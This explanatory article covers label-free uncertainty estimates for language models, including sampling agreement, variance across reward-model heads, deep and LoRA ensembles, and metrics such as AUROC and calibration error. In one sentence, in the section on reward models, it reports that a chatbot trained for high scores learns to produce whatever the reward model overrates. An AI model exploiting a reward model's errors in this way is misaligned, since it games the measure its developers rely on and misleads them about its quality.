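# Estimating Model Uncertainty Without Labels: Head Variance, Sampling Agreement and Ensembles

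## What is a label-free uncertainty estimate, and when is one needed?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers that read much the same whether they are right or wrong. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to give each answer a number showing how far to trust it. They can test these numbers against labels, which record whether each answer was right, but often nobody has labels. A label-free uncertainty estimate, or proxy, is a score that researchers compute from model outputs alone. Most such estimates measure disagreement among several predictions for the same input.

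Someone asked "What was the first overland road from Sweden to Finland?" on the history site of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The question was still unanswered when *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included it in a test set of 500 unsolved questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, replied that the road ran around the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia through Tornio, and that it was a formal route by the eighteenth century. The person who asked has no reference answer to check this reply against.

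To compute sampling agreement, one asks the same model the question repeatedly, say ten times, with some randomness in its word choice, and finds the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven of the ten name the Tornio route and the same century, agreement is 0.7. With an ensemble, one checks whether several separately trained models, or partly separate copies of one model, give matching replies. As Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, an ensemble compares models with one another, whereas sampling compares one model with itself. An ensemble also takes far more computation, because every member has to be trained and run.

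Head variance keeps the reply fixed and compares several scores for it. A head is a small output layer on top of a shared network, unlike an attention head, which sits inside the network. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods of this kind for reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a reply. Several heads score the same internal representation of the question and reply, and the spread of their scores is the uncertainty estimate. For the Tornio reply, five heads might all give scores near 2, or their scores might range from −1 to 3. The heads are trained on human comparisons between replies, which are expensive to collect, but nobody has to record which replies were factually right or how far apart the scores should be. The spread therefore measures uncertainty about a reply's rating, and only indirectly about its truth.

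Two other common signals do not require comparing predictions. Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes a single answer, and stated confidence is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. Stated confidence can be badly misleading. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model gives the wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, then puts its confidence at 100%.

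### Correctness labels and uncertainty labels

A correctness label records whether an answer is right. An uncertainty label records how uncertain a model should be about an input, which can be determined, for example, when the true distribution of answers is known. The two are easy to confuse, but they are missing for different reasons.

Correctness labels are missing when a question is new or when checking the answer takes an expert. Nie and colleagues used automated checks to screen out bad answers to their 500 unsolved questions and left the rest to human reviewers, because having experts assess everything would be costly and hard to scale. According to the project's web page, Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions*, answers by o3 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed the automated screen on 75 of the questions, and humans have verified four of its solutions. The leaderboard covers models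 that have since been superseded, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can solve. Better models don't ease the shortage of reviewers, because they produce more answers that need checking.

Open-ended answers are also hard to label, because many different texts can be correct. Chen and colleagues describe the usual workarounds. Early work on semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread, counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer passed a threshold of 0.3. Later work uses another language model as the judge. Both kinds of label are noisy, and moving the threshold can change which uncertainty method ranks highest.

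Uncertainty labels are even scarcer, because nobody can observe how unsure a model should be about the road to Finland. Even when the outcome becomes known, a single outcome doesn't reveal how likely it was. Whether or not a company defaults on its debt, we can't tell from that alone if the risk beforehand was 5% or 40%. One remedy is to give many people the same item and use the spread of their answers as the target. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbabilityBench* that the result then depends on a finite number of annotators and on the instructions they received.

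Their solution is to simulate a world. They set the probabilities of some hidden factors and a rule that turns those factors into an outcome, then write a memo that reveals only part of the information. Many hidden states lead to the same memo, so the memo doesn't settle the outcome, but they can calculate the outcome's exact probability given the memo. They can do this only because they built the world themselves. For example, one memo describes a healthcare company that has strong cash flow in a contracting economy and gets 80.7% of its revenue from its three largest customers. Given that memo, the company's probability of defaulting within a year is 0.123, so a model that reports 0.3 is too high by 0.177.

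### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Shorinwa and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o mini output 6 as the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. The digit is 5, and suitable training data would fix the error. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data itself, and more data would not remove it. Their example is tomorrow's temperature. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) traces the distinction in machine learning to risk analysis and reliability engineering.

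The question about the Swedish road involves both kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about when the route opened is epistemic, because old postal regulations or maps might settle it. But commenters on Stack Exchange objected that "road" means little for earlier centuries without a definition. The asker had to supply one, since no archive could have settled which meaning was intended.

For a set of models there is a standard way to separate the two, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution is spread:

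entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + remainder

The average on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, called mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question. If both give "yes" a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction and each model's own prediction all have one bit of entropy, so the remainder is zero and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one model gives "yes" 100% and the other gives "no" 100%, the averaged prediction still has one bit of entropy, but each model's own prediction has none, so the whole bit counts as epistemic. Repeated samples from a single model do not, on their own, allow this split. Ten different answers look equally scattered whether the question is tomorrow's temperature, which is uncertain, or a digit of the square root of 2, which is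 fixed but unknown to the model.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. A coin toss is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty, yet *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the seemingly irreducible uncertainty would be a lack of knowledge. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find that machine-learning papers use each term for several incompatible quantities, and that the remainder in the formula above can be a very inaccurate estimate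 of how much uncertainty more data would remove. The terms are still useful for asking why predictions disagree, but a number labelled "epistemic" needs more cautious interpretation.

### Scoring a proxy once labels are available

Uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so researchers usually test a proxy for it against whether the model's answers are correct. Liang and colleagues found that 146 of the 159 papers they surveyed used correctness as the target. *SpanUQ* (2026), a study using the model Qwen3-14B, scores each short span of an answer by how often other sampled answers contradict it, counting only those that take a position on it. The score uses no outside source of facts. Five annotators then judged 2,000 of the spans, and the share they judged wrong rose steadily with the score, from 5.8% in the lowest group to 87.6% in the highest.

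The most common single-number measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect estimate has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model answers six questions, and the uncertainty score for each is one minus its sampling agreement. The wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the right answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all three right ones, but the one at 0.1, which the model repeated in nine samples out of ten, scores lower than all three. There are nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong one scores higher in six of them, so the AUROC is 0.67.

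A risk–coverage curve follows more directly from how people might use the score. The model answers only when its uncertainty is below some threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate on those. For the same six answers, starting with the least uncertain:

| Uncertainty score | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | wrong | 1 of 6 | 100% |
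| 0.2 | right | 2 of 6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | right | 3 of 6 | 33% |
| 0.5 | right | 4 of 6 | 25% |
| 0.6 | wrong | 5 of 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | wrong | 6 of 6 | 50% |

Refusing the two most uncertain questions halves the error rate, from 50% to 25%. Refusing more raises it again, because the most confident answer is wrong. No threshold would work for a user who can tolerate at most 10% errors. The AUROC of 0.67 does not show this, which is one reason to report both the AUROC and the error rate after refusals.

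Spearman correlation suits targets that come in degrees. It replaces the scores and the targets with their ranks and measures how well the two orders match, from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for a perfect match. If the true uncertainties of four questions rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and the proxy ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.8. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses Spearman correlation for graded uncertainty targets and AUROC for right-or-wrong labels.

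None of these metrics asks whether a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of error. That is a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual error rate, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. With two bins, the scores below 0.5 in the example average 0.2, and one of those three answers is wrong, a gap of 0.13. The scores from 0.5 upwards average 0.67, and two of the three are wrong, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.07. (Six answers are far too few for a real measurement, and ten or more bins are common.)

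Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.67 and the risk–coverage table has the same risks in the same rows. But all six answers now fall into the lower bin, with an average score of 0.22 against an error rate of 50%, and the ECE rises to 0.28. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 instead brings the ECE down to zero, since half of the answers are wrong, but AUROC falls to 0.5, with ties counting as half a win. Dai and colleagues make the same point about a forecaster who reports the overall default rate for every company. The forecasts are calibrated, but nobody could use them to tell which company is in trouble.

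An uncertainty estimate can therefore rank answers well without giving accurate probabilities. Of the 146 papers that Liang and colleagues found testing uncertainty estimates against correctness, 81 reported only ranking metrics. A good ranking is enough for an editor who has time to check only twenty answers out of a thousand and needs to know which twenty to start with. But a clinic that will act on an answer only if the chance of error is below 5% needs the probability itself.

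Converting sampling agreement or head variance into a probability that an answer is right takes a modest number of correctness labels, and so does choosing a threshold for abstaining at a given error rate. Sampling agreement is easy to mistake for such a probability because it already lies between 0 and 1, whereas head variance is not limited to that range. If seven of ten replies about the Tornio road match, someone still has to check that answers with 0.7 agreement are right about 70% of the time on questions of that kind before treating the answer as 70% likely to be right. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests scores that need no training, but it uses up to 60 samples from each benchmark to set the cut-off above which it flags an answer as a likely error.

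## Why would disagreement track error?

If two models give different answers to a question with a single right answer, we know without labels that at least one of them is wrong. But two models that agree may both be wrong. Whether disagreement is a good uncertainty score therefore depends on how models come to make mistakes and whether they make the same ones.

### Numerical predictions

For models that predict a number, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between disagreement and error. Let y be the true value, vᵢ the prediction of member i of an ensemble, and m the average of the members' predictions. Each member's squared error splits into three parts:

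(vᵢ − y)² = (vᵢ − m)² + 2(vᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average over the members. Their deviations from m sum to zero, so the middle part vanishes, and rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(m − y)² = average of (vᵢ − y)² − average of (vᵢ − m)²

The squared error of an ensemble's mean prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance among their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby call this variance the ambiguity. It depends only on the predictions, so one can compute it on unlabelled inputs, but computing the average member error requires labels.

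Suppose five heads score a reply whose true score is 0:

| Head scores | Variance | Average member error | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The heads in the top row share a bias that makes them all score the reply too high by about the same amount, so their variance is low even though their mean is off by 1. Someone going by variance would trust them over the heads in the bottom row, whose mean is exactly right. Adding 100 to every score in the top row would raise the error to 101 and leave the variance at 0.08.

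The decomposition guarantees that the heads' average squared error is at least as large as their variance, because the squared error of their mean is never negative. If the heads are far apart, a typical head must therefore be far from the truth, although their mean may still be close to it. Their error may be small or large when they are close together.

Krogh and Vedelsby argue that networks fitted to the same examples are accurate near those examples and therefore agree there. Further away, each network extrapolates differently, so the error and the variance tend to grow together. They trained five small networks on 200 random points from a square wave and found a strong but imperfect correlation between error and ambiguity, their term for this variance. In a second experiment, they added training points one at a time, each time choosing the input with the largest ambiguity from 800 random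 candidates. The networks learned the function markedly better than with randomly chosen points. This was a toy problem with a single input variable. Krogh and Vedelsby also note that the argument fails if the ensemble is strongly biased, because its members then compute very similar functions and agree even far from the training data.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) reviews an older result about training a model many times, on different data or from different random starting points. The model's expected squared error is the sum of noise in the target, which no model could predict, bias, which is the error of the average model, and variance. Disagreement among the trained copies estimates only the variance. It will rank inputs by their total error if variance makes up most of that error, or if bias happens to be large on the same inputs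 as variance, but neither is mathematically guaranteed.

Wood and colleagues warn that people often cite the ambiguity decomposition as the reason all ensembles work, even though it holds only for squared error and a plain average. For right-or-wrong answers and a majority vote, the same amount of disagreement can help or hurt, depending on the labels. Suppose three classifiers vote and one dissents. If the majority is right, the average member error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0, so combining them helped. If the dissenter is right, the average member error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1, so combining them hurt.

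### Predictions in the form of probabilities

Classifiers usually output a probability for each possible answer, and the standard measure of disagreement among them comes from the entropy formula introduced earlier. The formula splits the total entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction, into two parts. The first is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, which is interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information, which measures the disagreement and is interpreted as epistemic uncertainty.

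*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the reasoning behind this reading. If we knew which ensemble member had the correct probabilities, there would be no epistemic uncertainty left, and the entropy of that member's prediction would be purely aleatoric. Since we don't know, we average over all the members. Mutual information is then the amount we would learn about the answer, on average, from finding out which member was correct.

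Here are three pairs of models answering a yes-or-no question, with entropy in bits:

| Probabilities of "yes" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, the two models favor opposite answers, but mutual information is close to zero because each model is uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as one of the measure's known weaknesses, since it can stay low when members spread their probability widely but in different ways. The bottom row corresponds to the case of the biased heads. If the answer is "no", both models are badly wrong, but all three entropy terms are near zero.

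The average member entropy can count missing knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty. A model may predict 50% because the outcome is a fair coin toss or because it has no relevant information. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that averaging the members' entropies makes sense in the first case but much less in the second, and that mutual information measures how far the members diverge, not how much information they lack. For example, two models with no training data on Swedish postal history might both put 50% on the Tornio route being in use before 1700. Archival records could settle the question, but the formula counts the full bit of entropy as aleatoric.

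Mutual information also measures different things depending on how the members came to differ, which can matter more than the formula for disagreement. In most ensembles, members differ because each training run started from different random weights. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that this disagreement mainly reflects randomness in the training procedure. They instead gave each member a different assumption about how far future inputs might depart from the training data. One member learned only from the hardest half of each batch of examples, another from the whole batch, and the rest from shares in between. Disagreement among these members was better than that of an ordinary ensemble at flagging unfamiliar inputs and at deciding when to abstain on medical data.

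Gillis and Trappenberg also give a parallel formula for numerical predictions. Each member outputs a mean and a variance, and the total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Head variance is the second term. A head that outputs only a single score, as reward heads often do, gives no variance to average in the first term.

### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

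The formulas so far separate error into parts but don't give the size of the unseen part. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found a condition under which disagreement gives the error rate. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method for training neural networks.) They trained the same image classifier twice on the same data with different random seeds, then counted how often the two copies disagreed on new, unlabelled images. If each copy has an error rate of e, the share of images they disagree on can range from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to 2e, if they never err on the same image. Since both copies learned from the same data, one would expect their disagreement to be near the bottom of that range.

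The disagreement rate was close to the test error, e. Copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, were trained on 10,000 images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection. Copies with different starting weights had an average test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. Copies that also had separate training data had an error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration of the ensemble as a whole. Treat the share of members voting for a class as the ensemble's confidence in it. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all the inputs where a class gets a share q of the votes, that class is right a fraction q of the time. Take a two-class problem and look only at the inputs where class A gets a share q. Two randomly chosen members disagree when one votes for A and the other for B, which has probability

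q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

On the fraction q of these inputs where A is right, a randomly chosen member errs if it votes for B, which has probability 1 − q. On the remaining 1 − q, where B is right, it errs if it votes for A, which has probability q. The member's expected error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is again 2q(1 − q). This holds for every value of q, so expected disagreement equals expected member error over the whole set.

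With 90% of the votes for A, disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If A is right 90% of the time, member error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.18. If A is right only 60% of the time, member error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, and disagreement is still 0.18, because nothing about the votes has changed. For unanimous votes the condition is stricter still:

| Votes for A | How often A is right | Disagreement | Member error |
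|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 | 0.20 |

The members of a calibrated ensemble never all agree on a wrong answer. When an ensemble does make such errors, measuring disagreement does not help estimate how many there are.

The error here is a typical member's, which can be higher than the majority vote's. If 90% of the votes go to A and A is right 90% of the time, the majority vote is wrong on only 10% of the inputs. The match that Jiang and colleagues observed is also between average disagreement and average error. They note that many individual images have more disagreement than error and many others have less, and that these differences roughly cancel. An accurate estimate of the overall error rate is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that disagreement picks out the wrong answers. Calibration at every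 level of confidence would support that claim, because error would then be highest where the votes are most evenly split.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking that an ensemble is calibrated on a set of inputs requires labels for those inputs, and with those labels one could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between disagreement and error is never larger than a particular measure of calibration error, but computing that measure also requires labels. They acknowledge this problem in their caveats and suggest that calibration may be safe to assume when the new inputs resemble the training data.

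Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so the assumption was weakest on the images where a warning would be most useful. Calibration was worse again on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but draws many of its pictures from another source. Yet the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement. It is encouraging that this relationship held even where the assumption was weak, but users can't tell in advance where it will fail. Jiang and colleagues had already found a few such cases. For networks pre-trained on a large photo collection, disagreement roughly equaled error across most changes of image style, but not when the networks moved from photos to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photos.

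Jiang and colleagues remark that the proof also applies to any single model that outputs probabilities. If the model is calibrated, two answers drawn at random from its output differ exactly as often as one such answer is wrong. This is the best theoretical argument for sampling agreement, and it assumes calibration, as the ensemble result does.

### Repeated samples and majority votes

Self-consistency samples many answers and takes the most common one. Drawing more samples provides more evidence, but only about the model's own output. For a given question and fixed settings, a model assigns some probability to each possible answer, and by the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the samples approaches that probability as the number of samples grows. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether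 or not it is true. The level of agreement converges on that answer's probability.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.40, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and various other answers the rest of the time. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote over 100 samples is right about 30% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 about 4%. As samples are added, agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, settles at 0.45. If the wrong answer had probability 0.95, agreement would settle at 0.95.

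Voting can still help a great deal when mistakes scatter, which is also why agreement can be informative. A sum has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so if the mistakes differ, the right answer can be the most common even when most samples are wrong. Bay and Yearick analysed a public record of 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small Meta model from 2024. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, while the most common answer was right on 45% of the problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the vote's successes came from problems where most samples were wrong but the wrong answers differed. The gains stopped at about 64 samples. By 256, the right answer had appeared at least once on 88% of the problems, but on nearly half of those the vote chose a wrong answer.

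Results on how many samples to draw do not establish whether the most common answer is correct. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples. The proof assumes that the most probable answer is correct. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, drop that assumption. Their method checks samples as they arrive and stops once it can certify, at a chosen error rate, that a given answer is the model's most common one. They describe this guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness". For the Tornio route, a certificate with a 1% error rate would mean that the model very probably gives the certified answer most often, but it would not establish where the road ran.

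The usual reason for expecting a majority to be right is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions: all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently, and each picks exactly one of two options. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026).

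Ten samples from one model are equally competent, and each normally gives one answer. Most questions allow more than two answers, unlike in Condorcet's setting, but this tends to help because the wrong votes can be split among several answers. However, the samples don't always meet the condition that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, which must hold on each question and not just on average. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 90% of samples on half of them and in 30% on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, and a large jury of independent voters who were each right 60% of the time on every question would almost never err. But with enough samples, the model's majority vote will be right on the first half and wrong on the second, so its accuracy will be 50%, compared with 60% for a single sample.

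Whether the samples are independent depends on whether we hold the question fixed. Across all of this model's questions, a sample is wrong 40% of the time. If the first sample on a question is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong rises to 62.5%, because the question is probably one of the hard ones. The samples are therefore far from independent across questions. With the question held fixed, each sample is a fresh draw from the model's probabilities for that question, so given those probabilities, the first result doesn't change the chance that the second is wrong. Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of dependence for the Llama model. When they pooled all problems, two samples on the same problem had a correlation in correctness of 0.40, almost all of it from differences in difficulty. Rerunning the same problem in separate sessions added only about 0.0007.

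Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether votes still behave like independent draws from fixed probabilities when the most common answer is wrong. For each question, they used other runs to estimate how likely the model was to give each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement for five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, it reproduced 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics, so fixed probabilities did not fully explain the agreement there. The GPT-4.1 answers were collected using a different procedure, which may account for the difference.

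Votes from different models violate the independence assumption of Condorcet's jury theorem more directly, because the models tend to make errors on the same cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that this dependence leaves an error that adding more models to the committee does not remove.

How much a vote count is worth therefore depends on a number that the votes do not supply. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula. If each voter is right with probability p, and the majority leads by d votes, the majority is right with probability

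1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

When p = 0.7 and the samples split 8 to 6 between two answers, the majority is right with probability 0.845. If ten samples split 7 to 3, that probability is 0.97 when p = 0.7 but 0.03 when p = 0.3. A 7–3 split is equally likely under both values of p, so we can't tell from the samples alone which value is correct.

### What a user without labels is assuming

Suppose seven of a model's ten replies about the road from Sweden to Finland name the Tornio route and the same century, and the other three differ. If the question has one right answer, at least three replies are wrong, whatever the model is like. Treating the agreement among the seven as evidence for the Tornio route requires further assumptions.

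One assumption is that the model's mistakes on such questions are spread across different answers, so an answer it gives often is usually true. A single error in a widely copied book or web page could break this, because the model might have learned the error and repeat it in every sample. For heads or separately trained models, the equivalent assumption is that any bias they share is small compared with their spread, or at least grows on the same inputs as the spread. Raising the number of samples from ten to a thousand would measure the 70% more precisely but would not test either assumption.

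The user also assumes that the question has one right answer. The three dissenting replies might use a different definition of "road", as the commenters on Stack Exchange suggested. The disagreement would then come from the wording, and some of the dissenting replies may also be right.

Reading 0.7 agreement as a 70% chance of being right also requires calibration on these questions in particular. Someone may have checked the model on a thousand trivia questions and found that answers with 0.7 agreement were right 70% of the time. But many sources repeat the answers to trivia questions, while the question about the road had gone unanswered on a site full of history enthusiasts. That is a reason to expect the model to do worse on it at the same level of agreement.

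## Does variance across heads or trained copies predict error?

Variance across heads or trained copies predicts error to some extent, depending largely on how much the heads or copies differ from one another. Networks trained separately from scratch tend to disagree on inputs unlike their training data, so high variance is a useful warning. But training even one large language model is expensive, and the affordable alternatives start from a single pretrained model and vary only part of it. These copies share the original model's gaps and biases, which their variance can't reveal.

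Most of the evidence below comes from reward models, the predictors of human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. This use makes shared errors more serious, because a chatbot trained for high scores will learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. An error that was rare at first can then become common.

### Ways to get several predictions

A deep ensemble needs the most compute of these designs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the standard method, which is to train several networks, five by default, on the same data and average their predictions. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse, perhaps because such a resample contains only about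 63% of the distinct examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so going from five to ten added little.

Gillis and Trappenberg give the usual explanation of why deep ensembles work. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and networks with different starting points end up at different settings. Deep ensembles have become the standard for judging methods that need fewer resources because of their results on independent benchmarks, although their lead shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated. An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation, memory and storage of one.

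The members of a language model "ensemble" usually share one pretraining run, which saves compute. Researchers take the pretrained model, replace its final layer with a new one that outputs a score, and fine-tune the whole network on human comparisons between replies. They repeat this with different random seeds to get several complete reward models. The models' weights all differ by the end, but they started with the same knowledge from pretraining.

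LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a typical correction is the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own corrections and its own output layer, so the members can process the same text differently well before the output. Eight members take little storage, but scoring a reply takes eight passes through the network.

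Using several heads on one frozen network takes even less compute. The network turns the question and reply into a list of numbers (an embedding), and each head computes a score from it. The network runs only once, however many heads there are. But if the embedding contains no information about whether a date in the reply is right, no head can reflect that in its score.

Test-time dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Leaving it on after training gives a slightly different prediction on every pass, and the spread of those predictions is the uncertainty estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg list two weaknesses. The networks produced by switching off different units are highly correlated, and the size of the spread depends on the dropout rate, which also controls how strongly dropout limits overfitting during training.

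| Design | What differs between members | Training cost | Cost of scoring a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | All weights, from the start | K full training runs | K passes |
| Fine-tuned copies of one base | Final layer's start and data order, then all weights | K fine-tuning runs | K passes |
| LoRA ensemble | Small corrections and output layer | K lighter fine-tuning runs | K passes |
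| Heads on a frozen network | Output layers only | K small heads | One pass plus K heads |
| Test-time dropout | Which units are off | One training run | K passes, or fewer layers repeated if dropout comes late |

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with test-time dropout by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters, for which every answer would be wrong. As they added members, the entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose much faster for the deep ensemble than for dropout, which still gave near-certain answers for some letters. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so even networks trained separately from scratch can share a mistake when an input resembles something they were trained on.

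In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, attention heads control how much each piece of text draws on other pieces. They pass information onward and don't each predict the answer, so comparing them would not give head variance.

### How a head ensemble produces its estimate

The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* has K = 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units. For a given question and reply, head k outputs a score rₖ. The reward r and the uncertainty u are the mean and standard deviation of these scores:

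r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √[ sum of (rₖ − r)² / (K − 1) ]

The range from r − 2u to r + 2u then serves as a confidence interval for the reward. Suppose five heads score three replies to the question about the road from Sweden to Finland:

| Reply | Head scores | r | u | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| B | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 1.58 | −2.2 to 4.2 |
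| C | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.2 to 1.0 |

The intervals for A and C don't overlap, so *RewardUQ* counts the preference for A over C as confident. A also has a higher mean than B, but their intervals overlap, so it counts the preference for A over B as unconfident.

The heads learn from pairs of replies in which somebody preferred one to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about such choices, the probability that a person prefers reply y to reply y′ is

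1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Training pushes each head to give high probability to the choices people made. The formula for this probability already allows for people choosing inconsistently, so *RewardUQ* treats all of u as epistemic uncertainty.

Training on the comparisons alone can make the variance less reliable in two ways, and *RewardUQ* adds a penalty against each. Heads trained on the same comparisons may become too similar, so one penalty grows with the squared distance between a head's weights and its random starting weights. Since every head starts with different weights, this preserves some of their initial differences, which should matter most for replies that the comparisons provide little information about.

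The other problem is that the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a head could add 100 to every score and fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose one head gives the preferred reply 2 and the other reply 1, while a second head gives them 102 and 101. Both heads assign the observed choice the same probability, 73%, but the standard deviation of their scores for the preferred reply is about 71.

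Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the added constant can differ between questions, which would make the minimum or median of several models' scores meaningless. *RewardUQ* uses their remedy, a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. The penalty is smallest when the scores sum to zero, so both heads in the example would move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* calls this centring crucial and often overlooked. But in its search over settings, the best head ensembles for some base models had no centring term and for others no starting-point penalty, so neither seems indispensable when the other is present.

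### Variance and error in fine-tuned reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, were early to test whether variance tracks error in fine-tuned language models. Their reward models predicted which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. Every ensemble member started from the same pretrained model, a small relative of DeepMind's Gopher with 417 million parameters in the main experiments. Gleave and Irving gave each member a new random final layer, then fine-tuned its entire network on a random half of the comparisons.

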